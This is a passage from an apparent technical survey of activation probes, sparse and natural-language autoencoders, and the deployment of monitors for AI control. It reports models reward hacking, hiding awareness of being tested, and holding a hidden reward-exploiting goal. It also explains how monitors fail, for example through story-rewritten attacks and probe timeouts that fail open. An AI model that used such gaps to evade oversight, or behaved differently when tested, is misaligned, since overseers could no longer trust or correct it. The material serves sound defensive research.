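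The long test prompts were far outside the training data. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000, mostly code from public repositories. Each long attack had a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

They tested linear probes with mean and moving-average pooling, as well as attention probes that first pass each vector through a small neural network. One of their new designs, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each of several scoring vectors and adds these scores up. Another calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. The two designs they kept from that search also relied on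 pooling similar to taking a maximum.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
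| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean-pooled linear probe and the ordinary attention probe worked on short prompts but missed most long attacks. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts and three quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window attention probe for further experiments. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better on them, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

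These error rates depend on the probe's cut-off as well as its design. When the team set the cut-off by counting missed attacks a fifth as heavily, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks.

The selected probe had more trouble with inputs with a concealed purpose. It missed 26% of conversations that became malicious over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The better way of combining tokens fixed the problem with input length but did not make the probe robust to an adversary, which is the harder requirement in a control design.

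Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. An attention probe takes little compute even on very long inputs, because it can keep running sums of the weights and weighted scores without revisiting earlier tokens. On the weighted test error in the paper's results table, the selected probe scored 2.64%, one rolling-window variant 2.50%, Flash 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The paper's text rates the rolling-window variant above all the language models, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it is fairer to call them comparable. Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model reduced the error further.

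Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but they don't say which design Google chose. The study covers only users' requests. To detect the model's own misconduct, a designer would need different labels and would have to read activations while the model works.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

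Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might copy a remembered solution when told to work one out, or write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire studied three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs.

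Goodfire took simple, labeled examples of synthetic code, averaged the activations for each class, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. According to Goodfire, the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by language models that monitor the chain of thought. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause a training run when a hack occurs, or to find and fix tasks that reward cheating before training continues.

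The high rate of hacking makes it easier for a detector to look accurate. If a monitor has 75% recall and a 20% false positive rate, 79% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs are hacks, but nearly all of them are false when harmful runs are rare. A company that wants to use such a probe on ordinary traffic should therefore measure the probe's false positive rate on honest runs.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate it most strongly. One passage describes processor makers who design chips to do well on speed tests. Another describes an image-translation system that used a nearly invisible signal to hide information for later use. Neither resembles the training examples, which suggests that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure rather than a pattern specific to code.

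Both passages are explicitly about cheating, so the probe may be responding to any discussion of cheating rather than to hacking itself. If so, it would also activate on an honest agent that wrote "I must not exploit the hidden tests". The hacks that text monitors missed are better evidence that the probe detects hacking, though a monitor can overlook something that is plainly in the text. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would help separate these explanations.

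The LessWrong post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found less benefit from probes. It studied hacks that a program can confirm from the output. The hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning were often low-effort and obvious, so a probe added little. Subtle hacks almost never appeared, so training couldn't reinforce them. Both results can be right, because a probe is only worth adding when the output doesn't show whether the model hacked.

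### Telling a property from its correlates

A probe, like any classifier, can learn a feature that tends to accompany the target property in its training data instead of the property itself. If every harmful example contains words like "bomb" and no harmless one does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting those words. Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, as Tsatsos (2026) recounts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Simple word-count classifiers did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

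One remedy is to match the wording of the two classes. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups of prompts and scored it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a group's alarming words. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone, represented as counts of words or short character sequences.

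On XSTest, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC in four model families. On prompts from other sources, the margin fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detected something beyond the wording of the prompts, but part of what they detected was whether a prompt seemed harmful.

Text baselines are worth running even when they aren't expected to perform best. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that probes and word-count classifiers tended to do best across their tasks, outperforming language-model monitors in six of nine cases. For a fair comparison, the text classifier should use the same labels, training-test split and rule for setting the cut-off as the probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) set up its control this way.

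Comparing a probe with a word-count baseline can't rule out that the probe uses a more sophisticated reading of the text. The monitored model understands the text, so its activations could help a classifier judge the conversation without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same model again on altered versions of each conversation.

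In their main experiment, a model judged whether the narrator of a personal anecdote had done wrong, after the user hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of trainable weights that used everything the model had stored about the conversation, so it was more powerful than a linear probe. The team trained one monitor on the original computation and another on each of three kinds of rerun: a paraphrase, the exact text packed into a single message, and the exact conversation with an added system prompt.

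For the 14-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the original computation, 0.95 on either rerun with the exact text, and 0.88 on the paraphrase. Across all the models tested, using the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best rerun. They helped more in cases where paraphrasing would have changed the label, where the wording is also less informative.

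Someone who has only the transcript and the model's weights could therefore recover most of what these monitors detected. But the experiment used one-token answers with written reasoning switched off, so it gives little guidance about an agent that forms a plan over a long task. To check that their method could detect something absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues added or subtracted a random vector from the model's activations, and the monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

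Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial: Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* recommends checking this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe used as an alarm doesn't strictly need this causal link, since a reliable correlate can still give a useful warning. But an attacker, or the model itself, could remove the correlate and keep the harmful behaviour, so the test set should include attacks that try to do this.

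### Fitting a probe to an architecture

The width of the residual stream determines how many weights a linear probe has. The models in Tsatsos's study have residual stream vectors of 3,584, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, so a probe built for one width can't be used on a model with a different width.

The best layer to probe also varies between models. Tsatsos scored every layer on held-out groups of training prompts and chose layers 17 and 18 for the two smaller models and 40 and 43 for the larger ones. For the smaller Llama model, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were left out, so several layers may work about equally well. A designer should repeat the search for each new model without using the final test data.

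A token position that works in one model can fail in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained last-token probes to separate tests from real use in six models. In five of them, the probes worked best in the middle or late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest, so the researchers also tried averaging the scores over all tokens for that model.

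The type of attention limits what information can reach the last token's activations. In Gemma 3 1B, each of the 22 layers with a 512-token window can carry information forward by at most 511 positions, or about 11,000 in total. If a harmful passage is 20,000 tokens back, a last-token probe can detect it only after one of the four layers that attend to the whole context. A probe that scores every token can detect the passage where it occurs, in any layer. Recurrent layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so a last-token probe on these layers depends on what that memory has kept.

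A probe trained on one model generally won't work on another, even if the two have the same width. The order of the numbers in a vector has no fixed meaning, and a model trained from a different random start can represent the same property along a different direction. Anthropic researchers studying sleeper agents found that their probes' directions worked across models with different hidden goals when the models shared a base model, but not across different base models.

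Models descended from one base model are a partial exception. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because a direction rotated by 30° keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of its length along the old one, so the old probe can still separate the two groups.

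This result covers only one property, and only successors with the same number of layers and the same width. Even if AUROC stays the same, every score can shift and the false positive rate at the old cut-off can double. A designer who reuses a probe on a successor should at least reset the cut-off using fresh examples from the new model. If the successor has a different width or number of layers, the old probe may have no matching place to attach, in which case the designer has to record new activations and train a new probe.

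## Translating activations into features and text

A probe detects only a property that its designer chose and labelled beforehand. When an agent does something unexpected, investigators often don't know which property to look for. They need tools that turn an activation into something a person can read, such as a list of tokens, a set of labelled features or a paragraph of English.

### The logit lens

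The logit lens needs no training. After its last layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, *W*, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with the stream *hₗ* after any earlier layer *l*:

- logits after layer *l* = *W* · norm(*hₗ*)

Suppose a user asks a 40-layer model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. After layer 24, the lens might give "Texas" a score of 5 and "Austin" a score of 3. If the last 16 layers add 4 to "Austin" and subtract 1 from "Texas" (ignoring normalisation), "Austin" ends with 7 and "Texas" with 4, so the model answers "Austin". The layer 24 reading predicts the answer badly, but it reveals an intermediate step, "Texas", that the model never wrote down.

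The lens is an approximation because it leaves out everything the later layers add. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, later layers may overwrite the top token, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. The readings are nearly useless in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older language models, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers.

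The tuned lens reduces this mismatch by learning a separate linear map for each layer that brings the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. It therefore predicts that output better, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. In the Dallas example, a good tuned lens might already return "Austin" at layer 24, and an investigator looking for unwritten reasoning would miss "Texas".

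Investigators can also apply the logit lens to the vectors of a latent-reasoning model or the intermediate states of a text diffusion model. In any model, the logit lens outputs only single tokens, which can't express an idea like "the user may be testing me".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder uses the active features to rebuild the activation:

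- *z* = *φ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)
- *ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h* is the original activation, *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *dᵢ* is that feature's direction in the residual stream. The function *φ* sets most strengths to zero. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible while penalising the autoencoder for using many features at once. For a step where an agent resets a password, *ĥ* might be 3.1 times a "passwords" direction, plus 1.4 times a "usernames" direction, plus smaller multiples of a few other directions.

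A person or a language model, not the autoencoder, labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict when a feature is active and still describe only a correlate of what the feature does. A dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept that matters.

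### Predicting tool calls from sparse features

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, May 2026) tested whether SAE features could warn an operator before an agent acts. It studied two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk. Looking something up was low risk, for example, while changing a password, sending an email or running a shell command was high risk.

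For each step, the researchers gave the model only the conversation up to that point and averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens. They did this at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma, passed the averages through existing SAEs, and trained linear probes on 200 to 2,000 selected features. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw activations. They then tested both kinds of probe, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools and formats.

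| Agreement with the correct label | GPT-OSS, SAE | GPT-OSS, raw | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, held-out Nemotron | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, held-out Nemotron | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Tool needed, BFCL | 87.6% | 84.7% | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| Risk level, BFCL | 46.6% | 52.2% | 43.7% | 52.9% |

Accuracy overstates how well the SAE probe predicts risk on Nemotron. Low-risk calls made up 89% of the GPT-OSS test steps, so a monitor that always predicted "low" would be nearly as accurate. The probe did catch 49 of 69 high-risk calls (71%). On BFCL, risk predictions were wrong about half the time, partly because Tatsat and Shater had to fit the benchmark's tools into risk levels designed for other tools.

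The probe for tool need transferred better. In 760 held-out episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. On the Nemotron test set, however, the probe flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

Raw activations predicted more accurately than SAE features in every case except tool need for GPT-OSS on BFCL. Tatsat and Shater still prefer SAE features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning, but the labels they found give limited help in interpreting those features. Leading features for tool need had labels such as "numerical values, sequences" and "legal and formal language", which describe a conversation's subject better than a decision to act. Several risk features concerned passwords and logins, which fits the high-risk category but could also reflect the topic alone.

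Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again. Removing ten features changed 4 of the probe's 10 decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. But this altered only the monitor's input, not the model's own computation. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that these features control tool calls. Showing that would require changing the features while the model generates its next action.

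### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method in May 2026, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

- The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's usual vector. It writes four or five short passages.
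- The reconstructor reads only that description and estimates the original activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from and adds a learned linear map at the end.

Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and its reconstruction:

- loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖², where *z* is the verbalizer's description of *h*

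The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries. After the training on summaries, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

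To test whether descriptions also became more informative, the team used five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they can be used to compare NLAs with each other but not to show that NLAs reveal anything the text doesn't.

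*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes harder tests with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The model was asked to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions than from the text, so its activations contained knowledge that it couldn't or wouldn't state when asked. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add on these questions.

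### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's auditors used an NLA to find unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will soon replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning in the published example never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

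Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this across 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model check whether the NLA's descriptions showed awareness of being tested. A transcript counted as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never expressed suspicion of being tested. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

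The absolute rates mean little because they depend on how many tokens the auditors sample. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the suspicion took up a small part of a very long response.

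The changes between conditions are better evidence. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the NLA measure in the expected direction, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. They are right that these experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested. But either kind of state is a concern for a control design, since a model could use it to behave differently in tests.

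### Why a fluent description can be false

The training objective rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "real user" for every activation that encodes a test, and the reconstructor learned the same code. Reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a human reader would conclude the opposite of the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a monitor will read a description correctly.

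Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. However, they found that the descriptions made many false claims about the input text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open-weight models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

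Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a monitor. The monitor, a language model, had to pick the true account of a conversation from several versions, where the false ones changed only one or two claims. It scored 12% with NLA descriptions for one open-weight model and about 25% for another, where 0% means no better than with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. It scored 92% to 100% with the transcript and at most 7% with the logit lens. In another test, a linear probe could detect from the activations when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

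Investigators can check some of an NLA's claims against the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. But the judge that gave the reward could check claims only against the text, so this training doesn't verify claims about the model's reasoning.

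A stronger check is to change the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Anthropic researchers had earlier done this with Claude Haiku 3.5 on the Dallas question, where replacing a "Texas" feature with a "California" one changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. With the NLA, the team found signs that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's residual stream. This redirected the rhyme only about half the time, so the result supports the description but doesn't show that the description was complete.

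### From investigation to live monitoring

NLAs are too slow to run on every token. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing generated fewer tokens by describing the average activation over a window of tokens. Wider windows made it easier to detect invented facts that ran through a long passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

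NLA descriptions are also a weak monitoring signal. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tried to predict which agents would obey malicious instructions they had read in emails or calendar entries, where the instructions were hidden. A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.85, the same as a simple classifier on the visible text. A classifier trained on NLA descriptions reached only 0.57, or 0.70 with three descriptions per activation. For one agent that had to look up a yoga class, the NLA described checking a savings balance, which appeared nowhere in the task.

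These tools are more useful for finding what to monitor. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, which led Anthropic to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for that beforehand. In a control design, investigators could run an NLA on suspicious episodes, test its explanation by other means, collect labelled examples and train a low-compute probe to detect the same problem in live use.

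The choice of layer affects what natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reveal. In a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in its reward system, an NLA just before the middle layer produced descriptions of those flaws. Descriptions from NLAs two thirds of the way through the model included specific biases but not the broader goal. Designers should therefore sample several depths, or use Bazzani and Mossing's version, which takes activations from many layers at once. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an existing NLA usually still worked after light fine-tuning of the model, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model.

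### What to record for an investigation

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks activations and the key-value cache as the most short-lived evidence in an AI system, because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. A company therefore has to decide before an incident whether to save activations or keep enough information to recompute them.

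Saving everything is expensive. If the residual stream has 5,120 numbers of two bytes each, a 100,000-token run takes up about 1 gigabyte for one layer and 49 gigabytes for 48 layers. Recomputing the activations requires much less storage, but the record has to include:

- every token the model received or produced, in order, including system prompts, retrieved documents and tool results
- the exact model version, numerical precision, serving software, settings and random seed
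- any memory carried over from earlier sessions and, for a mixture-of-experts model, which experts processed each token
- every edit the control design made to the activations, with its layer, position and strength
- the layers and positions the monitor read, its scores, and the version of the probe, SAE or NLA

An investigator who has the full token sequence can pass it back through the model instead of generating new tokens. Small numerical differences can remain because graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they handle together (*LLM-42*, 2026). In a mixture-of-experts model, such a difference could send a token to another expert, but existing software can enforce the recorded expert choices during a rerun (*AgentReplay*, 2026). A latent-reasoning model does not write its intermediate steps as tokens that can be replayed, so it is safer to save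 its reasoning vectors directly.

The replayed prompt must also match the original exactly. Early in Sinha's study, the prompts used to collect activations accidentally included the tool call the monitor was supposed to predict, which inflated the results. Sinha's records therefore include a hash of the prompt (a short code that changes if the text does) and a note of whether the prompt was an exact copy or a reconstruction.

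*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. A company could apply this to the text records of all runs but save full activations only around the steps that a live monitor flags.

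## From probe scores to decisions in a running system

Before a probe can stop a harmful command, software has to copy the right activations out of a running model, score them and pass the result to something that can act on it. Research tools for reading activations usually run one experiment at a time, while a company's servers handle many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside such servers.

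### Matching activations to requests

An inference engine is the software that runs a model for its users. Engines such as vLLM use continuous batching, so each pass through the model's layers processes tokens from many requests together. In the same pass, the engine may be processing several prompt tokens for one request and generating a single new token for another. At each layer, the engine stacks each token's vector as a row in one table, which doesn't show which request a row belongs to.

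Suppose requests A, B and C share a pass. The engine has already processed 8 of the 12 tokens in A's prompt and now processes the last 4. B and C are each generating one token, after 20 and 57 earlier ones. Counting from zero:

- Rows 0 to 3 hold positions 8 to 11 of request A, so row 3 is the last token of A's prompt.
- Row 4 holds position 20 of request B.
- Row 5 holds position 57 of request C.

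If B finishes, C may be in row 1 on the next pass. Undercurrent therefore uses the engine's schedule to work out which request is in each row at every pass. A mistake could stop the wrong user's request.

The library also has to copy the right vector. In vLLM's version of Llama-style models, a layer returns its MLP output separately from the residual stream, and the next layer adds them together. Code that copied only the MLP output would give the probe that instead of the residual stream it was trained on. Undercurrent adds the two itself and stops with an error if it doesn't recognise the form of a layer's output.

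Khatri checked this by running two tiny, randomly initialised models in both vLLM and a simpler research library and requiring the captured vectors to match within 0.1%. A designer should repeat the test for every new architecture, because a probe that reads the wrong vector still produces a score.

### Inline and asynchronous checks

An inline check makes generation wait for the probe, which can let the request continue, flag it or abort it. In the research library, an abort takes effect before the next token. In vLLM, the engine schedules a whole pass before it looks for aborted requests, so it generates at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. If the engine has to wait for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too.

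An asynchronous check puts the activations in a queue while the model keeps generating. This doesn't slow the response, but the model may write many more tokens before the probe raises an alarm. When the queue is full, Undercurrent can drop the oldest activation, drop the newest one or make generation wait.

Khatri tried all three with a deliberately slow probe, which took about twice as long per activation as the model took per token. When the library dropped activations, generation kept its normal speed but the probe missed about half of them. When generation waited for the probe, the probe processed every activation and throughput fell by 53%.

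Whether to run a probe inline or asynchronously depends on when the harm happens. If a chatbot is giving a user harmful instructions, each extra token may help the user, so an inline check is safer. A coding agent does its damage when a server runs its command, and it needs many tokens to write one. A control design could therefore check the agent asynchronously and hold each finished command until the probe has checked all the queued activations. It shouldn't drop any activations, since the dropped ones might contain the only sign of an attack.

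### When the probe doesn't answer in time

An inline probe can hang or crash, so Undercurrent lets the operator set a time limit and choose whether a request continues (fails open) or aborts (fails closed) when the probe exceeds it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks, where unchecked output is worse than a truncated response. In one sample configuration, the library aborts the request if a toxicity probe takes longer than 250 milliseconds.

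An attacker could exploit the check whether it fails open or closed. If it fails open, an input that slows the probe also disables the check. If it fails closed, the same input interrupts the service, and staff may switch the check off after enough interruptions. As a compromise for an agent, a designer could let the model keep writing while the system refuses to run its commands.

After five failures in a row, Undercurrent waits for that probe without a time limit and logs a warning, which someone has to be responsible for reading.

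### Scoring every token for cyber misuse

Khatri's measurements come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI tested a probe under realistic load on Beam, a large current language model that the company develops. The probe is designed to detect users who ask Beam for help with cyberattacks and replies in which Beam provides it.

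At each token, the probe reads the 5,120 numbers of the residual stream entering layer 26 and compresses them into 64 features. A small recurrent network called a minGRU then updates a memory of 128 numbers. For each number *m* in the memory, the update at token *t* is:

- *mₜ* = (1 − *gₜ*) *mₜ*₋₁ + *gₜcₜ*

The network computes the new value *cₜ* and the weight *gₜ* (between 0 and 1) from the current token's features. When *gₜ* is close to 0, the memory keeps its old value, so a suspicious request can still affect the score thousands of tokens later. The probe computes the final score by passing a weighted sum of the memory through a sigmoid. The whole probe has about 350,000 weights, and its compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

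The training set contained 52,387 conversations totalling 2.1 billion tokens. About half came from deployment and the rest from outside vendors and automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to get another to carry out attacks in a real or simulated computer environment. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action. A judge model then labelled about a million chunks by answering a fixed set of policy questions. It left a chunk unlabelled if the answers didn't settle whether the chunk was harmful. The test results also exclude unlabelled chunks, so real traffic probably contains harder cases than the test set.

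Alfano and colleagues found that a probe located harm much better when trained on a label for each chunk than on one label per conversation. They compared otherwise identical probes using a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. For locating harmful requests, chunk labels gave 0.90 and conversation labels 0.64 at the lowest learning rate tried. Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. A designer who wants to block single commands should therefore label single commands, but conversation labels may be enough for choosing which accounts to review.

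### How the probe compared with text monitors

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three language models that read each chunk and the text before it. They set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, then applied those thresholds to 6,282 new conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
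|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

The probe has a large lead on chunks, but on whole conversations it leads Kimi K3 by only 1.5 percentage points. Part of the lead on chunks comes from the probe flagging more of them, although it also did best when Alfano and colleagues compared monitors at equal false positive rates. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80% of harmful ones, compared with 73% for the best text monitor.

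The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on a million labels produced by the same process as the test labels, while the text monitors were general-purpose models given only a written policy.

The text monitors did better than the probe outside the setting it was built for. On single requests without a long agent session, all three separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe at low false positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset, the probe flagged 0.56% and the text monitors at most 0.09%, though the text monitors judged whole sessions and used their own thresholds.

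Alarms also have to come early enough to prevent harm. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (28%). It never raised an alarm in the other 168. An alarm after the first harmful chunk could still stop the reply if that chunk was a request, but would be too late if it contained a destructive command.

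The team also replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker called Shade. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. The study also did not test a model that tries to evade the probe, which Alfano and colleagues treat as a separate question for AI control.

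### The load on the servers

Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, 64 simultaneous users received 4.8% less output than without monitoring. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because five GPUs then produced slightly less than four had without the probe. Having the probe share a GPU with the model would be cheaper for a company with this setup, unless one extra GPU could score tokens for several copies of the model.

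Khatri found that eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. On a GPU, where the model runs much faster, the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token.

### Adding a slower second stage

Using a language model as a text monitor on all traffic is expensive. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were 2,000 tokens long, a text monitor would have had to process nearly a trillion tokens. A cascade reduces the cost by running a probe on every exchange and a text monitor only on those the probe flags.

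Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones. A text monitor with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate then reads only these 10,090 or so exchanges. It flags about 86 of the harmful ones and 200 of the harmless ones, so about 30% of the final alarms are real, compared with 0.9% of the probe's. Without the probe, the text monitor would have to read all 1,000,000 exchanges, and it would catch 95 harmful ones and raise 19,998 false alarms.

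These figures assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but both may flag the same legitimate security question or miss the same well-disguised attack. The table compares unrelated mistakes with the largest overlap that the monitors' error rates allow. It also includes a design that runs both monitors on every exchange and raises an alarm if either one flags it.

| Design | Caught, unrelated mistakes | False alarms, unrelated mistakes | Caught, shared mistakes | False alarms, shared mistakes |
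|---|---|---|---|---|
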